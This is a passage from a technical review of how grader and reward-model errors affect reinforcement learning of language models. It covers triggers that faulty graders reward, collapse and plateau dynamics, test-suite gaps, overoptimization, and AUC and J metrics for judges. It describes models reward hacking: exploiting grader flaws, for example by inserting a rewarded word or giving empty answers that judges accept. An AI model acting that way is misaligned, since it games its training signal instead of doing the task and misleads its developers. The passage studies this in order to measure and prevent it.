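| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |

A common phrase that accompanies wrong answers causes a collapse. In the first run, the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase of the same kind tends to disappear, because the policy writes it less often as it learns to answer correctly. Phrases that accompany right answers spread even if they start out fairly rare, because learning the task also makes them more frequent, and they then cause a plateau.

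Gupta and Joshi summarize the rule as the conditional advantage times the initial frequency, but a product does not fit these runs. In the order of the table, the products are −0.017, −0.008, +0.011 and +0.033. The best result comes from the run with a product of −0.008, and the worst from the run with about twice that, −0.017. Conditional advantage and initial frequency therefore have to be considered separately. The experiment used one model and covered too narrow a range of frequencies to establish a cutoff for "rare".

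The rule also leaves out how often the grader rewards the trigger. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, the Qwen policy began to collapse, started to recover after about 100 steps and ended below its result with clean rewards. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly delayed. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is defined using a correct grader, so it cannot depend on how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger. Comparing average rewards explains the result better. If the trigger is rewarded half the time, ordinary answers receive more reward once they are right more than half the time. At 80%, they must be right more than 80% of the time, which is close to the best this model achieved with clean rewards.

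Whether a grader's errors do harm depends on the policy as well as the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it was unharmed by the grader that ruined the other models. An error rate measured on answers from another source would not have revealed this difference.

### Test suites with real gaps

Planted triggers are artificial, and the best study of natural errors in test suites found almost no harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang compared training on the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, with training on about 105 generated tests per problem. Using the original tests lowered held-out accuracy by only the 0.2 points mentioned earlier. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance.

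The policy had opportunities to exploit the gaps in the tests. Before training, Zhang used 16 sample answers per problem to find the problems with weak tests. On those problems, 46% of the rewarded answers failed the larger test set, compared with 2% on the others. About half of all the rewarded answers that failed were wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the larger test set. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any rewarded answer, every rewarded answer failed the larger set, so all the positive reinforcement went to failing programs.

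Even so, Zhang found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the tests. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and training did not increase the share of rewarded answers that were wrong in these ways.

The result is reassuring but limited. Accuracy on the held-out problems rose by only about 2 points with either test suite, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were short. A larger model with more to gain from training might also learn to exploit more errors.

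### Why some errors spread and others do not

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for the conflict in *Wrong the Same Way*. A gap in one problem's tests accepts a particular wrong program for that problem, while the word "python" is accepted on every problem. They tested how much this difference matters by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong number for each problem, so the false positive rate was fixed. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number.

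Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong number, this share fell to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared one accepted wrong number, the share averaged 16.0% after training, and accuracy reached only 84.0%. The ten runs behind that average varied widely, and in five of them the share of wrong answers ended lower than it began. With GRPO, however, the shared wrong number's share of accepted answers rose by 66 percentage points.

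The number of problems that share an error matters because all the problems use the same parameters. Rewarding the error on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it on one makes it less likely on all of them. In a simplified version of the theory, the error grows if the share of problems where it is accepted, weighted by how often the policy makes it there, is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. An error that is accepted on every problem meets this condition until the pass rate reaches 100%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

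This also affects which errors are worth fixing. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed either the one shared error or an equal number of scattered errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones, and at a higher learning rate the difference was 38 points. The explanation fits both sets of results on language models, but Li and colleagues have not tested it on such models. If it is right, scattered errors should also become rarer, but in Zhang's runs they mostly stayed level.

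An error that affects many answers can also come from something the grader fails to check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A perfect grader could calculate which facts had decided each case. A simpler one checked only whether the facts in the explanation were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant extra facts. Trained on the simpler grader, the model cited about eight facts where three might be enough. The training reward reached 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the perfect grader raised the true reward to 0.87. Random errors only weakened learning. The simpler grader did harm in all ten replications, although the amount varied too much to predict.

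Language model judges can also make errors that a model learns to trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges accept empty or content-free answers, and that models trained against such judges have collapsed into producing them. This error is especially easy to exploit because the model can give the same empty answer to every question.

### Overoptimization and the limits of a KL penalty

Researchers had studied a similar problem before yes/no graders became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained policies on the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score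 followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance.

Ordinary random noise cannot explain the fall. If the smaller model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point is worth

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true score on average. That fraction is always positive, so the true score should keep rising, only more slowly than the measured one. For the true score to fall, the errors must be of another kind, which fits the later results on random and systematic errors. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since built the amount of preference data into a similar law.) A KL penalty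 only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy very close to its starting point. This can happen when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not extremely rare. Suppose rewards above t occur with probability 1/t² under the starting policy, purely because of errors. Raising that probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence is 0.08 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information) at t = 1,000 and only 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain a large reward with almost no KL divergence and without becoming more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty does lead to better answers. The two reward models that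 Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

A yes/no grader never gives a reward above 1, so this proof does not apply to it. Li and colleagues explain that, with such a grader, the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor, so right answers and accepted mistakes keep their original proportions. In the earlier example, there were about 19 right answers for every 4 with the trigger, so up to 83% of answers would be right. But on a question that the policy solves only 1% of the time, four out of five accepted answers would contain the trigger.

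Real training moves in small steps through shared parameters and may end up far from this solution. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for when it makes things worse. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the parameter directions that make right answers, accepted mistakes and rejected answers more likely. If the grader never rejects a right answer, q grows when

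(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to give right answers instead of rejected ones also makes the model favor accepted mistakes over right answers. It can also be negative, in which case it counteracts those mistakes. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted mistakes can make further accepted mistakes more likely. In a small simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

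### Occasional access to a correct grader

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect wrong answers that were accepted from the training record alone, even if the record includes every answer, verdict and parameter. As in Everitt and colleagues' argument, the record would be the same if every accepted answer were right, so a monitor needs outside information to detect the mistakes.

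Egashira and colleagues tested replacing the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. For errors that cause a plateau, using the correct grader once every ten steps was enough for performance to improve after a delay instead of plateauing. The policy still learned the trigger, but combined it with sound reasoning. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty grader accepted them all and produced no updates, so the policy learned almost entirely from the correct grader.

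The policy avoided collapse only when a correct grader scored every second step. When the correct grader scored steps less often, the policy still collapsed, though slightly later, because the faulty grader kept rewarding behavior that conflicted with right answers. The correct grader therefore has to do half of all grading, which is a lot if correct verdicts are expensive.

Checking only accepted answers may take less work. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, with a grader that looked at only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. When a correct grader checked a quarter of the accepted answers and training used the results to discourage mistakes, 95.2% were right. The task was simple and the original grader had one known flaw, so a judge with several unknown flaws might need many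 more checks.

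## Why the order of answers can matter more than the grader's accuracy

Error rates suit a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, but reward models and many judges give scores. Developers usually choose among these graders by accuracy, meaning how often their verdicts or pairwise rankings are correct. Accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a grader will train a policy. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, so a grader that misjudges how good the answers are can still be useful if it ranks them correctly.

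### GRPO uses only differences within a group

Subtracting the group's mean from a reward gives the same result as averaging its differences from all the rewards in the group:

rᵢ − mean(r) = (1/G) Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so adding the same amount to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the update unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per question, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. The higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other −1, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *GRRM* that a grader that reverses the order therefore pushes the policy the wrong way, and that tied scores produce no update.

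In larger groups, the size of the differences between scores matters too. Suppose two right answers score 0.6, five wrong ones score 0.5, and one wrong one scores 1.0. The grader correctly orders 10 of the 12 pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. Yet each right answer gets an advantage of only +0.08, while the overrated wrong one gets +2.55. Replacing the scores with their ranks in the group changes these advantages to +1.01 and +1.76. The overrated answer still gets the largest advantage, but by a much smaller margin.

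*GOPO* (2026) trains on the ranks of answers instead of their scores. In its tests with Qwen models and a learned reward model, rewards stayed higher than with GRPO throughout training, so the exact scores seem to have added little useful information beyond the order.

### How AUC relates to J

AUC, the chance that a grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, measures how well it orders answers. Ties count half. A yes/no grader gets the order right when it accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, and it produces a tie when it gives both the same verdict. Adding the two cases gives

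AUC = (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) + ½[(1 − FNR) × FPR + FNR × (1 − FPR)] = (1 + J)/2

For a yes/no grader, AUC and J therefore give the same information. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, also equals (1 + J)/2.

When right answers are rare, ordinary accuracy can rank a useless grader above a useful one. Suppose 100 of a policy's 1,000 answers are right. A grader that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a J of 0. A grader with an FPR and an FNR of 0.2 accepts 80 right answers and rejects 720 wrong ones, so it is only 80% accurate, but its J is 0.6 and its AUC is 0.8. By the formula of Rad and colleagues, training with this second grader would start at about 41% of the speed of training with a perfect one.

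*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which two judges had to find safety violations, which made up 8.3% of 1,000 responses. One judge was 90% accurate with a J of 0.49, and the other was 85% accurate with a J of 0.61. The goal was to compare models, not train them, but J matters for a similar reason. The measured difference in violation rates between two models is J times the true difference, so a low J makes a real improvement look smaller.

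### Two reward models with the same best-of-n gain

Developers also test graders by best-of-n selection, in which a model makes n attempts at a problem and the grader picks the one with the highest score. This test depends only on which answer ranks first, whereas GRPO uses every score. For example, suppose four of eight answers are right, and the grader ranks one right answer first, then the four wrong ones, then the other three right ones. Best-of-8 selection succeeds. But if the scores run from 8 down to 1, the wrong answers average 5.5 and the right ones 3.5, so training favors the wrong ones.

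Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that best-of-n results can mislead. They trained reward models to judge whether a software agent had solved a programming task, based on the record of its work and its final code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, best-of-n selection raised the success rate by 4.7 points with reward model A and 4.5 points with reward model B. But in reinforcement learning, A supported steady improvement, while B made training unstable until it collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

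Grader A was also about three times better calibrated. A grader is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sorted attempts into ten bins by score and took the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin.

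They argue that poorly calibrated scores bias the policy's updates. But their derivation uses raw scores as rewards, while the algorithm they trained with standardizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does. If a grader replaced every score s with 0.45 + 0.1s, it would be very badly calibrated, but the advantages would not change. Calibration should matter more when a program adds the score to another reward, because the scale then determines the score's weight in the total.

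The comparison cannot show whether order or calibration caused the difference, because the reward models also had different training data. Both were trained on 20,000 examples, but A's came from several policies and sources and included two successes for every failure. B's came from one source, contained attempts by a different model from the one B later graded, and included four failures for every success. B may have been worse at judging the policy's own attempts.

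Shum and colleagues then added the score of their final reward model to a reward based on tests. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with this combination, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. The reward model by itself produced faster progress at first but weaker results later. On four other sets of tasks, it did about as well as tests alone. A poorly calibrated reward model with similar best-of-n performance did much worse, scoring 10% to 21% where tests alone scored 18.5% to 33.3%.

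### Why AUC has to be measured within each question

Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over 16,000 attempts at once, 32 for each of the 500 tasks. A grader can do well on a pooled AUC like this just by recognizing which questions are easy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The grader gives a score of 1 to all ten answers to the easy question, nine of which are right, and a score of 0 to all ten answers to the hard question, one of which is right. The pooled AUC is 0.9, which corresponds to a J of 0.8. But the AUC on each question is 0.5, and a policy trained on these scores with GRPO would learn nothing, because all the scores in each group are tied.

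Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its parts:

pooled AUC = λ × within-question AUC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUC

Here λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both answer the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' example, λ is 18%. With 500 tasks and the same number of attempts at each, it can be at most 0.2%. So at least 99.8% of the comparisons behind the 0.095 gap between A and B were between attempts at different tasks, which GRPO never compares. The best-of-n test has limits, but it did compare attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues also plotted scores for eight random tasks, and A separated successes from failures more clearly than B. That evidence is more relevant to training, but eight tasks are too few to be conclusive.

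The relevant measure for GRPO is the within-question AUC, the probability that the grader scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, with ties again counting half. It excludes questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Zhou and colleagues weight the remaining questions equally, while Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, weight them by their number of right–wrong pairs. When grading is accurate, GRPO's weighting falls between the two, because the size of its update grows with the square root of the number of pairs.

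The two versions of AUC can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet judge answers without an answer key. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses a model's internal signals after only four tokens to predict whether its answer will be right.

| Grader or predictor | Pooled AUC | Within-question AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet on factual questions | 0.855 | 0.735 |
| Claude Sonnet on research mathematics | 0.457 | 0.489 |
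| Internal signals after four tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |

On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a predictor given only each problem's difficulty reached a pooled AUC of 0.873, even though it couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with a model's certainty, meaning how strongly it favors the tokens it writes. In all five models and with all four measures, certainty was better at distinguishing easy questions from hard ones than right answers from wrong ones. Some training methods use certainty as the reward, and they depend on it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

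Chen and colleagues offer a reason for the judge's failure on mathematics. They assume that a judge without an answer key must solve the problem itself and accept answers that match its own. If it solves a share c of the problems, and its mistakes rarely match those in the answers it grades, it accepts a share c of right answers and almost no wrong ones. Its J is then c, and its AUC is (1 + c)/2. Sonnet solved 57% of the factual questions, which limits its AUC to 0.78. It solved 27% of the mathematics questions, little better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Allowing for mistakes that match by chance, its AUC limit on those questions is 0.54. The argument does not apply when the judge has a rubric or can check an answer more easily than it can find one.

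### Accurate scores that barely differ

Even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly does not guarantee fast learning. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) and other early studies found that more accurate reward models do not always produce better policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a mathematical reason. Training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write, however well it ranks them.

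Razin and colleagues measure reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. The basic policy update weights each answer by how far its score is from the average. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. If the grader gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5. If it gives them 0.51 and 0.50, it still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the weights are one hundredth as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

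To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to give answers that people would prefer. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for human judgment and defined the true reward. They built five ordinary reward models by varying how many of the training examples came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of the six models, and accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

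| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training with an inaccurate reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training,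 the true reward stopped rising sooner under inaccurate models and could fall.

The negative correlation for accuracy does not support a strong conclusion. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's own answers. Only the artificial sixth model breaks this pattern, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. The last column is more clearly useful in practice. It shows that accuracy on other models' answers, which public benchmarks usually measure, was lowest for the reward model with the highest variance and the best accuracy on the policy's own answers.

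These runs also used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would scale the squeezed scores back up, so the perfectly accurate model should do much better with GRPO. But the division also enlarges the grader's errors, so low variance is still a problem for GRPO if the grader is noisy.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. Suppose a question can be answered in two equally good ways, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that often uses the first method and almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first. It will learn slowly from the other, which gives nearly all of the policy's answers the same low score.

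Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied between policies. The reward model with the lowest score on a public benchmark had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in training reward but not in true reward, because it ranked answers too inaccurately.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

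Two graders can also rank equally many pairs correctly and make errors of very different importance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on training. In the simplest version of their theory, the push on an answer y is

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If the policy almost never writes an answer, π(y) is so small that a wrong score hardly matters. And if a poor answer gets the wrong score but still falls below the average, the policy learns to avoid it anyway.

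A grading error can even help if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes them 1%, 10% and 89% of the time. The average reward is −0.80. Training pushes an answer up in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average. This push is 0.1 × 1.60 = 0.16 for the mediocre answer, about nine times the 0.018 for the best one. The policy comes to write the mediocre answer almost every time, the average rises to nearly 0.8, and the best answer, now even rarer, is only about 0.2 above the average. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training encourages only the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre answer can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

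Scoring a bad answer above the best one is harmful because it can make the policy prefer the bad answer. Giving a bad answer a moderate score can also do harm if that answer is common, because training may stall on it as it did on the mediocre answer.

Helpful errors require answers of intermediate quality, so they cannot occur when every answer is either right or wrong. But they matter when deciding whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting requirements. When one requirement was much easier to satisfy, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. In some cases, partial credit succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

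The theory also suggests a different way to measure accuracy. Each example in an ordinary test has one preferred answer and one or more worse ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the preferred answer the highest score. Under harm-aware accuracy, it also passes if every worse answer scores below the policy's average score for that prompt. For example, if the average is 0.5, a reward model that gives the preferred answer 0.3 and a worse one 0.4 passes, because training will discourage the worse answer. But training will also discourage the preferred answer, and harm-aware accuracy doesn't count that mistake, which may matter if good answers are rare.

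Shang and colleagues compared the measures by training four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation below about 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently improve the predictions.

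### How far to trust a measure of order

These weak correlations also give reason to doubt that within-question AUC predicts training results well. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing answers to the same prompt, which avoids the problem with pooled AUC, but it still predicted training results poorly. However, they used answers from other models, and their task judged quality on a scale instead of marking answers right or wrong. Within-question AUC might predict better when measured on the policy's own answers in tasks with right and wrong answers, but none of these studies tested this across many graders.

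Results with judges also support this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions and found that more accurate judging did not always produce a better policy. Asking one judge for ratings from 0 to 10 instead of yes/no verdicts lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, judges decided which revisions of an agent's written instructions to keep. A judge with a within-question AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful revisions, while one with an AUC of 0.620 accepted a third of them. The better judge did not improve the final results, however, because it also rejected many useful revisions.

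Any measurement taken before training can also become outdated as the policy changes. In the earlier example of a grader that accepts every answer containing a trigger, the AUC falls from 0.975 at the start to 0.54 once 90% of the answers contain the trigger.

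## How often model graders agree with experts

Most tests of model graders report how often the grader's verdicts match those of human experts, rather than J or AUC. Agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy, so it needs to be converted before it can be used to draw conclusions about training.

### From agreement to J

If half of the answers in a test are right, agreement is the same as balanced accuracy, or (1 + J)/2. That gives

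J = 2 × agreement − 1

so 85% agreement means J = 0.7. If the errors are also symmetric, the FPR and the FNR are both 15%.

The formula fails when most verdicts are the same. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with criteria for judging the answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians judging the same case agreed about 78% of the time. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician 77% of the time, but its J would be 0.

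Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each say yes to a random 77% of cases agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of them. The physicians' kappa is therefore (0.780 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38, and the grader that always says yes gets 0.

Kappa and J are closely related. If p is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the grader accepts, then

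κ = J × 2p(1 − p) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

J and kappa are equal if half of the answers are right, or if the grader accepts as many answers as are right. Otherwise they can differ a lot. A grader with an FPR and an FNR of 20% each has a J of 0.6 whatever share of the answers is right, but if only 10% are right, its kappa is 0.35.

Medical studies often report macro-F1 instead. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". If the grader and the experts answer "met" equally often, J = 2 × macro-F1 − 1.

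### When the expert is also wrong

These conversions treat the expert as always right. Suppose a judge and an expert are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. With balanced classes, 82% agreement converts to a J of 0.64, but the judge's true J is 0.8. If the errors are symmetric and independent, the measured J is the judge's J times the expert's, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

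The same rule gives a rough estimate of how good the experts are. If two equally good experts have a kappa of 0.51, each has a J of about √0.51 = 0.71. But the correction is valid only if the judge and the expert make errors independently. If both miss the same plausible mistake, their agreement overstates the judge's accuracy.

There may also be no clear right verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas found that how strict each physician was in general explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of it.

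### Judges compared with experts

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested nine configurations of current models as judges. Two physicians judged one answer to each conversation, and a review group settled their disagreements. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with two groups of physicians as graders of 11 models' answers to 250 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, compared an automated grader with the majority vote of three physicians on one model's interpretations of 159 laboratory reports.

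Outside medicine, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 model judges on answers to questions about documents. The judges and three human annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it no, half or full credit.

The table shows kappa except in the first two rows, where the judges' figures, and the experts' figures in the second row, are estimates of J from macro-F1.

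| Test | Size | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | 60,896 expert verdicts | about 0.42 | 0.38 |
| *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 | 82,500 criteria | 0.51 to 0.57 | about 0.54 |
| Hisada and colleagues, nine configurations | 997 criteria | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Zhao and colleagues, automated grader | 1,296 criteria | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Han and colleagues, judge with the highest kappa | 1,994 answers | 0.81 | 0.80 |

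The figures for judges and experts are close in every row, and they vary more between rows than within them. Judges do well where experts agree with each other. This suggests that clear criteria matter at least as much as the choice of judge, although the tests also differ in language, subject and model.

All nine judge configurations that Hisada and colleagues tested agreed with the final labels more than the two physicians agreed with each other. This does not show that the judges are better than physicians, because the judges were compared with the final labels, while each physician was compared with another fallible physician. Under the square-root rule, each physician has a J of about 0.71, the same as the best judge. On 52 overlapping cases from the English HealthBench, where individual physicians had supplied the labels, judges reached a macro-F1 of about 0.67, compared with 0.73 between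 physicians.

Newer or larger models were not clearly better judges. In the Japanese test, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single GPU, had the highest kappa, with Claude Opus 5.5 practically level. GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest.

Two of these tests, by Hisada and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, are weak evidence about the comparisons that GRPO makes. They used one answer per case, so the judges never had to tell a better answer from a worse one to the same question. As with pooled AUC, a judge can do fairly well just by recognizing which criteria answers usually meet. The same problem affects a result in *ClinConsensus*. A Qwen3-8B judge trained on physicians' verdicts agreed with two groups of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other (a macro-F1 of 0.826 compared with 0.772). The judge was trained on other models' answers, but apparently to the same 250 cases,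 so it could have learned which criteria physicians tend to credit.

Kappa can also penalize a judge for a constant shift in its scores, which doesn't change GRPO's updates. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the human ones, but its kappa is only 0.45.

### Rubric items on which models disagree

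*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of results. It tested how well judges could tell whether an answer satisfied one item of a rubric, such as a required format or a length limit. On the easier part of the test (2,034 items), balanced accuracy ranged from 63.8% to 89.9%. On the harder part (1,452 items), it ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, which corresponds to a J of 0.11 to 0.70.

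How Pan and colleagues built the test affects both ends of that range. Four models first judged a large pool of items, and the researchers dropped those on which all four agreed. The four then judged the remaining items again, one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easier half. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments, and the items on which both reached the same verdict became the harder half.

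On each hard item, at least one of the first four models must therefore be wrong, which lowers their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest-scoring judge, was one of the four. The highest-scoring judge, o3, had helped to choose the labels. But judges that played no part in building the test differed almost as much. GPT-4o had a J of 0.12 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.66.

The labels are also imperfect. Two human annotators judged a sample of 160 items from both halves and settled their differences by discussion. The labels matched their verdicts 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. A good judge's true J may therefore be higher than its measured J, unless the judge makes the same mistakes as the models that chose the labels.

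The way a judge applies the rubric also made a large difference. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it graded a whole rubric at once without explaining its verdicts. When it graded one item at a time and reasoned first, its balanced accuracy was 82.2%, which raised J from 0.27 to 0.64. But extra thinking does not always help. In the Japanese medical test, where the prompt already asked for an explanation, turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3.8-27B lowered its kappa from 0.70 to about 0.65.

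### Error rates of different graders

Agreement and kappa do not show whether a grader accepts too much or rejects too much, so the next table gives both error rates where both are known. Where only one is known, the table gives the highest J that rate allows. Most of the figures come from studies that Gupta and Joshi cite.

| Grader | Task | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
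| Rule-based checkers | General science | unknown | 42% to 65% | at most 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Original test suites | MBPP (Python) | 15.3% | unknown | at most 0.85 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | Medical criteria | 8% to 9% | 35% to 40% | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Weak judge | Medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
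| Weak judge | Science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The row for GPT-5.1 is calculated from figures in *ClinConsensus*. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. These shares and the macro-F1 for each group (0.779 and 0.738) determine both error rates.

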